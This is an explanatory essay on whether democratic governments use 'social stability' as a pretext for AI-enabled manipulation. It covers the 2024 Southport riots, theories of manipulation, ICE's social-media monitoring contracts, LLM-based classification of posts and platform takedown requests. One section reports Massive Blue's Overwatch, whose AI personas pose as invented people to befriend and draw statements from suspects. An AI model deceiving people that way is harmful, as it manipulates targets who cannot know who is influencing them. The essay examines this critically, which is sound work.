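# Social stability as a pretext for AI-enabled manipulation in democracies

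## What social stability, manipulation and pretext mean

Democratic governments keep order by policing the streets, but they also monitor public posts, ask online platforms to take some of them down, refer individuals to programmes meant to stop people from supporting political violence, and pay for campaigns to change minds. Officials justify all of this as necessary to prevent disorder. Artificial intelligence reduces the labour each activity takes, since software can read millions of posts, rank people by predicted risk and write a different message for every recipient. Critics fear that governments will use the prevention of disorder as cover for steering public opinion. Whether a particular activity justifies that fear depends on what stability is, which kinds of influence count as manipulation, and how a pretext differs from a reason.

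### The riots of summer 2024

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old, Axel Rudakubana, attacked a children's dance class in Southport, a town in north-west England, murdering three girls and injuring ten other people. Within hours, social media users were claiming that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker called "Ali Al-Shakati". Police said the next day that the name was wrong, but they could not legally identify a suspect of that age, and contempt of court rules, which protect trials from prejudice, prevented them from releasing other facts. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported in *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) that false or unfounded claims about the attacker drew 155 million impressions on X by 9 August. X listed the false name among its trending topics, and TikTok offered it as a suggested search. The committee also cited a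 "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people for the name, but that figure adds up the followers of accounts that used it, so it is an upper limit on how many people saw it.

Rioting began in Southport and spread to many other towns. Crowds attacked mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers, BBC News reported in *MPs reject two-tier policing claims in 2024 riots*. Police made more than 1,500 arrests, according to About Manchester's *Parliament committee finds no evidence of two tier policing*.

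The police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, was cautious about how much the posts had mattered. Its May 2025 report, *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*, described the causes as complex and concluded that the speed and volume of online content "further fuelled" the spread of the disorder. It found no conclusive evidence that any specific group or network had planned and coordinated the riots. It also found that the people who incited violence were mostly disaffected individuals, influencers or groups, not criminal factions or extremists, and that their ideology or political views had little to do with the incitement. HMICFRS's *Terms of reference for a rapid review* (2025), published four months earlier, however, began its account with far-right groups spreading false information and mobilising demonstrators. Both descriptions may be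 accurate, since a group can exploit a riot it did not plan, but they suggest different remedies.

Inspectors interviewed over 330 people from across the police service and examined police documents and data. That is a reasonable way to judge policing, but it cannot show how many rioters had seen the false claims or how many would have rioted anyway.

The MPs went further than the inspectors, reporting "overwhelming evidence" that online activity, including the algorithms that choose what users see, played a key part in driving the violence. Some of their own witnesses warned against blaming social media alone. Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, thought "dangerous fictions" about the killer had helped spark the unrest, according to PoliticsHome's *More Southport style attacks without action on misinformation warns committee*. Nobody has measured the causal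 effect, but the false claims came before the violence, calls to violence circulated on the major platforms, and organisers used closed groups on Telegram and WhatsApp. A government that wanted to interrupt this activity was responding to a real danger.

Much of the speech in question was lawful, however. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee heard that the Online Safety Act, Britain's 2023 law on the duties of platforms, would not have covered much of it even if the Act had been fully in force. The Act's duties apply to illegal content such as explicit calls for violence, but not to a wrong guess about a murderer's name. Police arrested one X user on suspicion of sending false communications, but the case ended without a charge for lack of evidence. Officials therefore faced posts that they thought dangerous but could not prosecute. A government is most tempted in that situation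 to rely on monitoring, quiet requests to platforms and messages of its own.

### Three aims under one name

Social stability is the absence of serious disorder or violent conflict in a society. As a policy aim, it is also called public order, social cohesion or the reduction of community tension. These terms can cover at least three purposes: preventing violence, reducing hostility between groups, and protecting a government or its policies from opposition.

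After Southport, one post might have urged readers to burn down a particular hotel, another might have said that Muslims are dangerous, and a third that ministers had lost control of the borders and should resign. Platforms have separate rules for the first two kinds of post. Meta told the committee that during the unrest it removed 24,000 posts for violence and incitement and 12,000 for hate speech. No platform has a stated rule against calling for ministers to resign, and in a democracy no such rule should exist, because opposition is how voters replace a government.

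In practice the purposes overlap. A single angry post can do all three things, and a phrase like "community tension" can describe both a planned attack on a mosque and a neighbourhood's fury about a housing decision. Reducing hostility is the hardest aim to classify. Hostility can come before violence, and a government has good reason to care about it for its own sake. But most people who resent another group never riot, so a policy aimed at resentment has to reach a great many people to affect the few who might.

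The inspectorate's advice after the riots raises the same difficulty. HMICFRS criticised the police for failing to learn from earlier outbreaks, including how to react to "changing public sentiment", and urged forces to counter false narratives online. This is a sensible way to avoid being surprised. But once officials try to change public sentiment, rather than only watch it for signs of an attack, they have moved towards population management, which means steering the opinions and conduct of a whole public or group instead of acting against particular people who threaten violence.

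### Persuasion and manipulation

Governments can steer opinion legitimately through persuasion, which means changing what people believe or want by giving them reasons or information they can examine. They do this whenever they argue for a policy. Research on AI often uses the word more loosely. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) counts as AI persuasion any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, whether or not anybody intended it. This broad definition is convenient for experiments because a shift in belief is easy to record, but a finding that a chatbot "persuades" does not establish whether it gave anyone a good reason.

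*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses "persuasion" in the narrow sense and contrasts it with coercion and manipulation. A manager who wants staff to work late can persuade them by explaining that summer shoppers stay out longer, or by offering overtime pay. The manager can also coerce them by threatening to sack anyone who leaves. Staff who face that threat have no acceptable alternative, but they know why they are staying. People who are manipulated don't know what is influencing them, because the paper defines manipulation as deliberate, hidden influence on someone's decisions. It usually works by exploiting a cognitive or emotional weakness, and targeting makes it worse because an influence fitted to one person's weaknesses is harder to resist. The influence must be hidden to count as manipulation, but it doesn't have to exploit a weakness or be targeted.

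Manipulation does not require lying. Minnesota once truthfully told residents that 90 per cent of them paid their taxes, hoping to get the rest to pay. Susser and colleagues consider this "plausibly manipulative", depending on how the state conveyed the message, because it may have hidden its purpose.

Robert Noggle doubts that manipulation has to be hidden, since nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure all happen openly. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) adds the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential campaign, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion and a voiceover hints that Barry Goldwater would start a war. He finds it hard to see anything deceptive in that appeal to fear, yet writers often treat the advertisement as a model case of manipulation. Susser and colleagues answer examples like these by arguing that people who know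 someone is trying to influence their feelings, and give in, either could not resist, which makes it coercion, or acted on a bad reason.

Noggle's alternative starts from two families of tactics, trickery and pressure, which he describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026). Trickery leads people into something faulty, such as a false belief, an emotion that does not suit the situation, or attention to a side issue. Pressure makes refusal unpleasant without ruling it out. In 2025 he proposed that both tactics work by inducing a mistake, since people who give in to pressure act against their own better judgement. Theorists disagree about whose standard decides what counts as a mistake, and this matters for governments. Suppose officials sincerely overrate a threat and frighten the public about it. They have manipulated people if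 the test is whether the fear is objectively excessive, but not if the test is whether the officials themselves believe it is excessive.

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a third definition, under which a statement or action is manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This makes manipulation a matter of degree. It also builds a value judgement into the word "sufficiently", as Susser and colleagues object, because nobody can apply the test without first deciding how much reflection a message should prompt.

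### A true message from a hidden source

The definitions agree in the following invented case. After two nights of rioting in a city, the interior ministry pays the owners of a popular parents' page to publish a photograph of a child crying outside a burnt-out library. The photograph is genuine and the caption is accurate. Ministry staff chose it from a dozen others because it made test readers ashamed of the rioters. The page doesn't mention the ministry. It has become a front group, an organisation that appears independent but carries messages shaped or paid for by someone else.

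For Susser and colleagues this is manipulation, because the ministry has exploited readers' ordinary assumption that a parents' page represents parents in order to reach their emotions. For Noggle the answer depends on what error the reader has made. Shame or sorrow may be a fitting response to a burnt library, so the feeling may contain no error. On his account the ministry has still tricked readers, who hold a false belief about who is behind the page and give the picture the weight of a neighbour's opinion. Sunstein's test is how much the page gives its readers to think about. A lone photograph offers little, and concealing the sender removes a fact that any reflective person would want to weigh.

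If the photograph carried the ministry's name, the hidden-influence objection would mostly disappear, because readers could work out why a ministry would show it to them. Noggle's objection could still apply. If the fire was trivial and the picture makes it seem like a catastrophe, the emotion is out of proportion whoever's name is on it. Sunstein's objection might also apply, in a weaker form.

The three accounts agree about concealed sources but disagree about open appeals to emotion. The agreement is useful for anyone investigating a government, because payments and contracts leave records, while arguments about whether a feeling was excessive tend to go unresolved. A definition broad enough for both problems would treat manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits weaknesses in it, often by staying hidden. AI matters here mainly because it makes targeting easier.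 Burtell and Woodside pointed out in 2023 that a company that hires a celebrity cannot film hundreds of personalised advertisements, whereas a chatbot can tailor its message to one person. The ministry in the example could use AI to show different people different photographs.

Governments can also manipulate people by keeping information from them. The political theorist Alan Ware, whose work Noggle discusses, included withholding information among the ways one person covertly shapes another's choices. On this view, a platform that quietly shows a post to fewer people because officials asked it to is helping to manipulate its readers.

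Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Many would excuse this, though the interrogator ought to have used an honest method if one would have worked just as well. The example is a weak defence for a government facing riots, because the interrogator manipulates one person, who has planted a bomb, while a covert campaign manipulates thousands who have done nothing. Noggle also argues that manipulation appears to undermine the consent on which democratic legitimacy rests. And after Southport an honest method was at least partly available. The Home Affairs Committee, another committee of MPs, concluded that the lack of official information had created a vacuum in which misinformation grew, which suggests that releasing more facts sooner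 might have limited it.

### Two kinds of pretext

A pretext can be a false reason, where officials say they are preventing disorder but want something else. It can also be an overstretched reason, where the danger is real but the measures go further than it justifies. The difference matters because sincere officials can also overreach, as when one who fears another riot builds a system to monitor everyone.

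A mismatch between the stated threat and the actual targets is the best evidence that the stated reason is false, particularly if the mismatch exists from the start. If a unit set up to prevent riots spends its first month on journalists who criticise the minister and ignores people calling for arson, preventing riots is probably not its purpose. Internal documents that give another motive would settle the question, but outsiders seldom see them in time. Secrecy is weaker evidence, because police need to keep suspects from learning that they are under surveillance. But police have no comparable need to hide a programme's existence, cost or general rules from legislators and judges, and a government that does so invites suspicion that its stated reason would not withstand scrutiny.

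The evidence for an overstretched reason is different. Either the targets fit at first and then widen, from people urging violence to people spreading rumours to people who are merely angry, or the programme continues after the threat has passed. Neither pattern is conclusive, since threats do return and officials acting in a hurry make honest mistakes about whom to watch. But an outsider can establish overstretch by comparing the measure with the danger, without proving what anyone intended.

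Openness also counts in a government's favour. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee used the riots to argue for measures that would outlast them, including routinely demoting misinformation identified by fact-checkers, so that posts stay online but fewer people see them. Even if this goes too far, it is not a pretext, because the MPs published their reasoning, attached a condition about free expression and left others free to disagree.

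A pretext can also make an open campaign manipulative, for example if a government lies about why it is calling for calm. Susser and colleagues do not regard graphic health warnings on cigarette packets as manipulative, since smokers understand what the pictures are for. They then imagine that officials had ordered the warnings because the alcohol lobby paid them to drive smokers towards drink. Smokers would then rightly feel manipulated, even though the packets looked the same.

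### The case for democratic self-defence

Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional scholar who had emigrated to the United States, made a serious argument in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937) that democracies should do more than wait for their enemies to break the law. He observed that fascist movements had used free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament to win power, and had then abolished all three. He saw fascism more as a technique for taking over a state than as a body of ideas, and thought it worked because democrats felt bound to extend every freedom to people who meant to destroy democracy. He proposed laws to ban private militias and political uniforms, limit incitement and, where necessary, prohibit parties.

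West Germany built a version of this into its 1949 constitution. Its Constitutional Court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 the court declined to ban another far-right party, the NPD, because it saw no realistic prospect of the party achieving its aims.

The usual objection is that the people in power decide who counts as an enemy of democracy, and have a strong incentive to include their opponents. The German arrangement answers this in part, because a court decides and the proceedings name the party and let it defend itself. Covert messaging and mass monitoring have none of these safeguards. Loewenstein's argument also concerns organised movements that want to end democratic government. It gives much less support to measures against a loose crowd of disaffected local people, which is roughly what the inspectorate found in 2024, and hardly any to measures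 against the far larger number of people who shared a rumour and stayed at home.

A government that wants to act on speech before it turns into violence usually starts by monitoring what people post. It can press platforms to remove posts it dislikes or show them to fewer people. It can refer people it is worried about to a counter-radicalisation programme, which aims to stop people from coming to support or commit political violence. It can also send messages to the many others it has no grounds to refer. With a large language model, an AI system trained on text to write and hold conversations, it can now talk to each of them separately.

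## Monitoring public speech for signs of unrest

Police can read public posts as freely as anyone else, and for years the main limit on how much they read was the number of officers available. Software has removed most of that limit. A modern monitoring system collects posts, discards those that look irrelevant, classifies the rest, identifies who wrote the worrying ones and alerts an official. People choose what the system looks for at each step, and those choices determine whether it finds people planning violence or people complaining about the government.

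### From a post to an alert

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully, described such a system in unusual detail when it sought a contractor. The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You’re Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025) reports on the request.

Monitoring starts with collecting material. ICE asked for material from social networks, blogs, message boards, chat channels and public records such as court files. Monitoring companies generally get posts by buying data feeds from platforms or automatically copying public pages.

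The contractor then narrows the collection by searching for key terms and places. Keyword searches are imprecise. A search for a hotel's name finds posts by someone who wants to burn it down, but also posts by a local reporter or a guest with a complaint, and it misses posts that misspell the name. Filtering by place is also difficult because most posts don't include coordinates. ICE wanted a contractor who could locate people "beyond standard geo-tagging", which in practice means inferring their location from other clues.

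The remaining posts need labels. ICE wanted to know whether a post threatened the agency and whether its sentiment was positive, neutral or negative.

When a post counts as a threat, the contractor tries to identify the author by matching accounts across platforms, running photographs through facial recognition and searching public records. ICE asked for the person's legal name, Social Security number, addresses, phone numbers, vehicle registration and employer. If the contractor could not find all of these, information about possible relatives and associates would help.

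An imminent threat triggers an alert at any hour. Everything else goes into a report that reaches ICE by 11 each morning, with screenshots.

### What language models changed

Before large language models, developers who wanted to sort posts by meaning usually either counted words from a list or paid people to label thousands of examples and trained a classifier on them. They had to repeat the labeling and training for each new category and language.

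Language models made monitoring public speech much cheaper. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, had ChatGPT label tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing. It was more accurate than crowd workers on most tasks and cost less than $0.003 per label, about a thirtieth of what the workers cost. At that price, an agency could label a million posts for under $3,000.

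The models also work across languages. In *GPT Is an Effective Tool for Multilingual Psychological Text Analysis*, Rathje and colleagues (2024) tested them on tweets and headlines in 12 languages, including several African languages with few software tools. The models matched human judgements of sentiment, emotion and offensiveness more closely than word-counting methods did.

The most important change for civil liberties may be that monitoring is now more flexible. An official can define a category in a sentence, such as "posts urging people to gather outside asylum hotels", and the model will look for it. Rewriting that sentence as "posts hostile to the asylum policy" takes a few seconds and needs no new data, budget or contract, so little remains to slow a shift from monitoring threats to monitoring opinions.

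Judging tone and intent remains the weak point of automated monitoring, and people find it hard too. In January 2010 Paul Chambers, worried that snow would ground his flight, joked on Twitter that he would blow up Robin Hood Airport in Yorkshire if it did not reopen. The airport did not think the threat credible, but police arrested Chambers and magistrates convicted him. The High Court did not quash the conviction until 2012. No software was involved. A current language model would probably recognise the joke, but an agency that fears missing a real bomber may tell the model to pass on anything doubtful, in which case the joke would still reach an officer.

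Quotation causes a different error, because someone who repeats a threat to condemn it uses the same words as the person who made it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić et al., 2024) reports that language models often confused quoting hateful language with using it, and so flagged people who were arguing against hatred. Explaining the distinction in the model's instructions reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

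Dialect is a third problem. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. Those classifiers predate today's models, so the figure may no longer hold. But the bias came from the people who labelled the training examples, and an agency can reintroduce it by checking a new model against old human labels. Because almost nobody who posts angrily is planning an attack, even a small error rate can mean that most of the people flagged are harmless.

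### ICE and "negative references"

ICE said the monitoring was for safety. It told bidders that threats against its leaders, staff and buildings had increased over the previous two years, and that some of this activity had grown into physical attacks on its facilities and on employees' homes. An agency facing such threats has good grounds to look for them online. According to The Independent, both Democrats and Republicans have stressed the need to watch for threatening rhetoric, and the FBI sought a similar service in 2020.

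But ICE wanted contractors to report on more than threats. It asked them to count all negative references to the agency, and to count separately the threats against its leaders, employees and facilities. It also wanted warning of possible "disruption" to its operations, a category broad enough to cover a peaceful protest or a neighbour's message that agents are in the street. It told contractors that empathy with a group that has "violent tendencies" could be a sign that someone might carry out a threat.

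A tally of negative references does not put anyone under investigation. ICE sought names where the contractor found a threat, or language that could lead to violence and had "reached a level of concern", though it did not define that level. The tally may have an innocent use, since hostility might rise suddenly before an attack, but it is a poor indicator when the same report already includes a direct count of threats. A surge of criticism after an unpopular raid would raise the tally whether or not anyone was in danger.

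The request did limit contractors to publicly accessible sources, and it barred them from getting around privacy restrictions or interacting with the people they watched. Some of what ICE wanted would be hard to get under these rules. It sought deleted messages, which a contractor might have saved before they were deleted, but also the websites a person visited before making a threat, which public posts rarely reveal.

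In December 2026 the *Christian Science Monitor* and the Investigations Lab at UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center published an investigation of the programme. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises the investigation's account of a May 2025 work statement, which shows that ICE had kept both the sentiment labels and the psychological profiles. In August 2025 ICE published a privacy assessment, required by American law, that approved the continuous monitoring of public posts by two of its offices. ICE does not notify people whose posts it captures. *Inside ICE's Plan to Monitor 'all Social Media Activities'* (lamplighter, 2026) reposts passages of the *Monitor* article in which the assessment advises people who want to avoid monitoring to post nothing or restrict who can see their posts.

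Critics call the safety argument a pretext. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, told the *Monitor* that ICE appeared to be using threats "as an excuse" to pursue people whose speech it dislikes, a remark reproduced in EPIC's *Inside ICE’s plan to monitor ‘all social media activities’*. Wilkins (2026), in *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly*, argues that an agency interested only in immigration enforcement would spend its resources on enforcement instead of monitoring. This is unconvincing, because any agency whose staff face attacks will spend money protecting them. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former chief privacy officer at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, objected more narrowly that threats to agents cannot justify "wholesale monitoring" of everyone else. The procurement documents support Callahan's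 objection better than Scott's, because they show a real danger but also monitoring broader than that danger requires. ICE has overstretched the safety argument, though the argument is not necessarily false.

The Intercept found the 2025 request nearly identical to one that ICE had issued in 2020. The list of networks to monitor still included Vine and StumbleUpon, both of which had closed by 2018. Whoever drafted the request seems to have reused old paperwork rather than designed a new tool to target critics of the second Trump administration. The tool could still do harm, because any administration that inherits it can use it to count and profile critics.

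### What ICE has actually run

Reports of the plan often fail to distinguish between requests, approvals and working systems. The firmest evidence of a working system is the older contract. ICE employed Barbaricum, a Washington intelligence contractor, from March 2020 to September 2025, a period covering Joe Biden's presidency and parts of both Trump terms. HigherGov, which compiles federal contract data, puts the contract's value at about $6.0 million. The hours invoiced between 2020 and 2024 equal the work of two to four full-time employees each year. The invoices show that a service ran, but a team of that size could not have read "all social media activities" in real time. Either software did nearly all the work or the coverage was much narrower than ICE's language implied.

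The successor contract is less certain. HigherGov's *Internet Based Threat Risk Mitigation and Monitoring Services* (2025) lists a February 2025 ICE forecast for a follow-on contract worth $5 million to $10 million. In June, ICE invited small businesses to describe what they could offer, in a notice carried by SAM Daily's *Threat_Mitigation_and_Monitoring* (2025), but this was market research and did not commit ICE to anything. In September, with the old contract about to expire, ICE paid Barbaricum $95,000 for 30 more days of the same service, according to Federal Compass' *ICE Office of Professional Responsibility Awarded Contracts*. Together with the August privacy assessment, these records establish that ICE wanted the monitoring to continue, had approved it and paid for at least another month, but not that a contractor has since delivered everything on the list.

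Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) describes ICE's five-year, $5.7 million contract for licences to Zignal Labs, an AI monitoring platform that the Pentagon and the Israeli military also use. The licences are evidence that ICE staff can use the platform, but not of what they search for.

In October 2025, ICE's deportation branch drafted a separate plan, the *Lead Development and Open-Source Intelligence / Social Media Contract* (2025), under which analysts would use online material to find people to deport. Techdirt's *How ICE’s Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025) covers ICE's request for contractors to do such work around the clock. Finding people whom ICE has legal grounds to deport raises its own questions, but it is not a search for unrest, and evidence about one programme should not be treated as evidence about the other.

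### The lawsuit over anonymous critics

When public clues do not reveal who runs an account, a government can demand the name from the platform. On 16 November 2026, four anonymous users of Bluesky, Instagram and X sued to stop federal prosecutors from doing this. *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury* (Robinson, 2026) reports that prosecutors had issued at least 35 grand jury subpoenas to platforms in an inquiry known as "Investigation 18". A grand jury is a panel that decides in secret whether to bring criminal charges, and its subpoenas compel companies to hand over records.

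The plaintiffs in *Bluesky Poster 1 v. Pirro* argue that a federal grand jury investigation into anonymous ICE critics is a bad-faith effort to gather intelligence on people and retaliate against them for protected political speech, in violation of the First and Fourth Amendments. In the ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026), their lawyers call the lawsuit the first systemic civil challenge to such subpoenas. DHS called any claim of an attempt to "squash" free speech "categorically FALSE" and said that ICE investigates credible threats.

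The suit challenges the subpoenas, not the monitoring programme, though news coverage tends to conflate the two. Nobody has shown that the programme identified these four users. If the court examines what they posted, it will have evidence about targets that outsiders normally lack. The 35 subpoenas would support the government if they concerned threats to kill agents, and the plaintiffs if they concerned insults.

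In June 2026, in a case outside the lawsuit, two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, a New York content creator, while she was working at a polling site. They gave her a written warning about a post that named the agent who had fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis, and asked her to delete the post. She refused. DHS later alleged that she had published the agent's home address, which she denies. Maxwell reports that she has not been charged. Naming an officer involved in a killing is ordinary public debate, but publishing someone's home address can put them in danger, so the dispute depends on evidence that Gonyea has had to request from the government.

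### Britain's national monitoring team

British ministers wanted better monitoring because the 2024 riots had surprised the police, and the inspectorate had then found forces ill-equipped to deal with online content during disorder. In July 2025 *The Telegraph* reported that the Labour government was setting up a National Internet Intelligence Investigations team. The report drew on a letter from the policing minister, Diana Johnson, to the Home Affairs Committee. The team would be part of the National Police Coordination Centre, which moves officers between forces during major events.

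Johnson described the team as a "national capability to monitor social media intelligence" that would advise local forces on how to use what it found. The government argued that a rumour crosses force boundaries in minutes, so the 43 forces in England and Wales should not each have to spot it alone. Chris Philp, the Conservative shadow home secretary, accused Keir Starmer of policing opinions because he could not police the streets, and Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, called the unit the start of state control of free speech.

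Both sides were describing the same activity, because a team looking for the next Southport has to read a lot of lawful anger about migration. Early warning differs from surveillance of opinion mostly in what the team does with what it reads. A police commander deciding where to send officers on Saturday needs to know that calls to gather at a certain hotel have tripled since Thursday, but doesn't need the names of people who agree with the protest. A team that passes on places and times, and identifies individuals only when they urge or threaten violence, can do the job ministers gave it without building files on critics.

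The number of posts a monitoring team flags is not very informative by itself, because a high figure could mean a dangerous week or a low threshold for flagging. It would be more useful to know how many flagged posts called for violence, how often disorder followed, and how many led police to contact the author.

### AI personas that talk to suspects

ICE barred its monitoring contractors from interacting with the people they watched, but Massive Blue, a New York company, sells American police an AI system designed to do so. The system, Overwatch, runs invented people who exchange messages with suspects on social media and by text. *This 'College Protester' Isn't Real*, published in April 2025 by the technology news site 404 Media with *Wired*, described Overwatch using contracts and a company presentation obtained through records requests.

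Massive Blue's personas included a pimp, a "college protester" and a child for use against traffickers. One, which it labelled a "radicalized AI", was a lonely, divorced 36-year-old woman interested in baking and activism. The company advertised the product for border security, school safety and the fight against human trafficking.

Pinal County, Arizona, agreed to pay Massive Blue $360,000 from a state anti-trafficking grant for round-the-clock monitoring and up to 50 personas. The county sheriff's office said its investigations were continuing and had produced no arrests so far. Yuma County, also in Arizona, tried the product in 2023 for $10,000 and did not renew because it "did not meet our needs". Massive Blue declined to give details, arguing that disclosure would endanger investigations and victims. The presentation shows that the company thought police would want a fake protester,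 but it is not evidence that any force deployed one at a protest.

Talking to someone, unlike reading their public posts, can produce statements they would never otherwise have made. If a persona spends three weeks sympathising with a frustrated student and then asks what he would be willing to do about it, the persona has partly shaped his answer. The exchange is manipulation under the hidden-influence definition because the student has no way of knowing who is influencing him, and it is trickery under Noggle's because he holds a false belief about his new friend. A persona can also get into private groups that a monitoring system cannot access.

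Human undercover officers already do all of this, and many people accept it when the target is a trafficker. But an officer can keep up only a few false identities, so supervisors have to choose which suspects justify the time. Software that can maintain 50 makes it practical to befriend people against whom there is little or no evidence. Protest groups would be affected even if police never used the product on them, because members who know that such personas exist have a reason to distrust every newcomer.

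### Whether monitoring makes people speak less

Callahan says that ICE's programme has a chilling effect, the lawyers' term for people giving up lawful speech for fear of the consequences. Most of the evidence on chilling effects comes from an earlier episode, Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The disclosures gave researchers a clear date on which millions of people learned that the government might be watching.

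Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. Views dropped sharply after the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, and a previously rising trend turned downwards. Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first circulated in 2014, found that people also became less likely to search Google for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Both studies record what people did rather than what they remember doing, which is a considerable strength. However, other events in the same months could have changed what people looked up. The studies also measure only reading and searching, and someone who stops looking up "dirty bomb" may still criticise the government.

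For *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of 255 participants that the government monitors online activity, then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes and asked how willing they would be to comment on it or share it. The reminder made people less willing to express a minority view, mainly those who considered surveillance justified. Random assignment makes it unlikely that something else caused the difference, but the study measured what people said they would do, which is weaker evidence than their actual behavior.

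PEN America, a writers' organisation, surveyed more than 500 American writers in October 2013. Because of surveillance, 16 per cent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic, and 28 per cent said they had cut back on social media or avoided it. Writers who cared about surveillance may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages are not reliable estimates for the public.

Other findings suggest that the effect can be limited or brief. Sören Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, found that interest in privacy rose after the disclosures but soon faded, with little lasting change in behaviour. Pan and Siegel (2020), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, found that imprisoned Saudis criticised the state less after their release, while their followers continued to criticise it. Although Saudi Arabia is not a democracy, direct contact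 with the state may also silence people elsewhere more reliably than a general awareness of being watched. If so, a visit like the one Gonyea received would do more to suppress speech than the daily count of negative references.

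## Government requests to remove or demote posts

Officials who find a worrying post may want it removed, or at least shown to fewer people. Only the platform can do either, so the state has to order or persuade the company to act. The post's author has much better protection against an order than against a request.

### Four routes to a restriction

A court order, or an official's order under a statute, binds the platform. A report from a recognised flagger is not binding, but the platform reviews it ahead of others because it has agreed to give priority to certain public bodies, charities or researchers. Officials can also use the same reporting form as any other user and cite the platform's own rules, or email a contact at the company to describe a problem and ask what the company is doing about it.

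| Route | Who decides | Does the author find out? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court or statutory order | A judge, or an official with legal authority | Often, unless the law keeps the order secret | To a court |
| Recognised flagger's report | The platform, ahead of other reports | Often of a removal, rarely of who reported it | Usually to the platform |
| Ordinary report under the platform's rules | The platform | Often of a removal, rarely of who reported it | Usually to the platform |
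| Informal request | The platform, at least formally | Almost never of the request | None against the request itself |

A government official can get a post removed by reporting that it breaks the platform's rules, even if the government has no power to ban it. Those rules prohibit a good deal of legal speech, including some false medical claims. The post's author can complain to the company, but has no government order to challenge in court.

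A request becomes informal pressure when the company has reason to fear the consequences of refusing. American lawyers call this jawboning, and the US Supreme Court considered a case about it, *Murthy v. Missouri*, in 2024. Officials don't have to make threats, because a company can infer that it would be wise to help when the request comes from the department writing its future regulations.

### How one decision reaches many posts

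After removing a video, a platform can store a numerical fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and compare new uploads with it to avoid reviewing the same video again. Many systems also catch slightly altered copies, such as cropped or compressed ones, often without anyone looking at them. The match does not depend on why someone posted the video, so the platform can remove a reporter's post exposing the clip as well as a rioter's post using it to recruit.

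Classifiers extend a moderation decision to posts that are not copies of the original. Platforms train them on past decisions, so each removal can become an example of what to remove next. Suppose moderators, prompted by officials, take down several posts accusing the police of bias. After retraining, the classifier may give similar complaints a high score, including ones no official has seen. A company that moderates with a large language model can reword the model's instructions instead of retraining it.

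Platforms can also use the same scores to demote posts, moving those with high scores down users' feeds. They often don't tell the authors, who cannot easily distinguish demotion from a lack of interest, so few appeal.

Facebook reported that in April 2020 it put warnings on about 50 million Covid posts based on about 7,500 fact-checking articles, or nearly 6,700 posts per article. Fact-checkers made those judgements, not governments, and a warning is milder than a removal. But a platform can apply a decision that began with a government request to many more posts in the same way, so the number of posts a government flags may greatly understate its influence.

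### Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit

Britain's unit for flagging posts began as a temporary arrangement. Susannah Storey (2025), the senior civil servant who oversaw it, described its history in evidence to the public inquiry into the pandemic. Russian disinformation about the 2018 Salisbury poisonings prompted the culture department to set up a policy team. In March 2019 the department created a Counter Disinformation Cell, which was to operate only at times of heightened risk, such as elections. It activated the cell for that year's European and general elections, and again on 5 March 2020 for Covid. During the pandemic response the cell became a permanent team, the Counter Disinformation Unit. The government renamed it the National Security and Online Information Team (NSOIT) in October 2023.

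The cell had up to 50 staff at its peak, from several departments. It also hired outside firms, including Logically, which used AI to monitor false claims under contracts worth about £1.9 million between January 2021 and August 2023. Staff searched public posts for key terms and checked doubtful claims against sources such as NHS guidance and the BBC. When a post seemed harmful and in breach of a platform's rules, they could report it as "trusted flaggers", a status that Twitter, YouTube, Meta and TikTok had given them. According to Storey, a second official reviewed every proposed referral, staff could not refer posts by elected politicians or journalists, and the platform made the final decision.

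Some of this work dealt with real dangers. In early 2020 a false theory that 5G caused Covid led people to damage phone masts, and the cell worked with platforms to update their policies on the subject. In March 2022 the unit reported a Russian embassy tweet claiming that actors had posed as victims of the attack on a maternity hospital in Mariupol, and Twitter removed it.

Storey considers this wider engagement with platforms more significant than the referral of individual posts. She is probably right, since a change of policy can affect every post on a subject. This engagement is also harder to scrutinise, because a list of flagged posts would not include those a platform removed under a rule the government had encouraged it to adopt. The platforms had a reason to listen because the same department was preparing the future Online Safety Act, which would regulate them.

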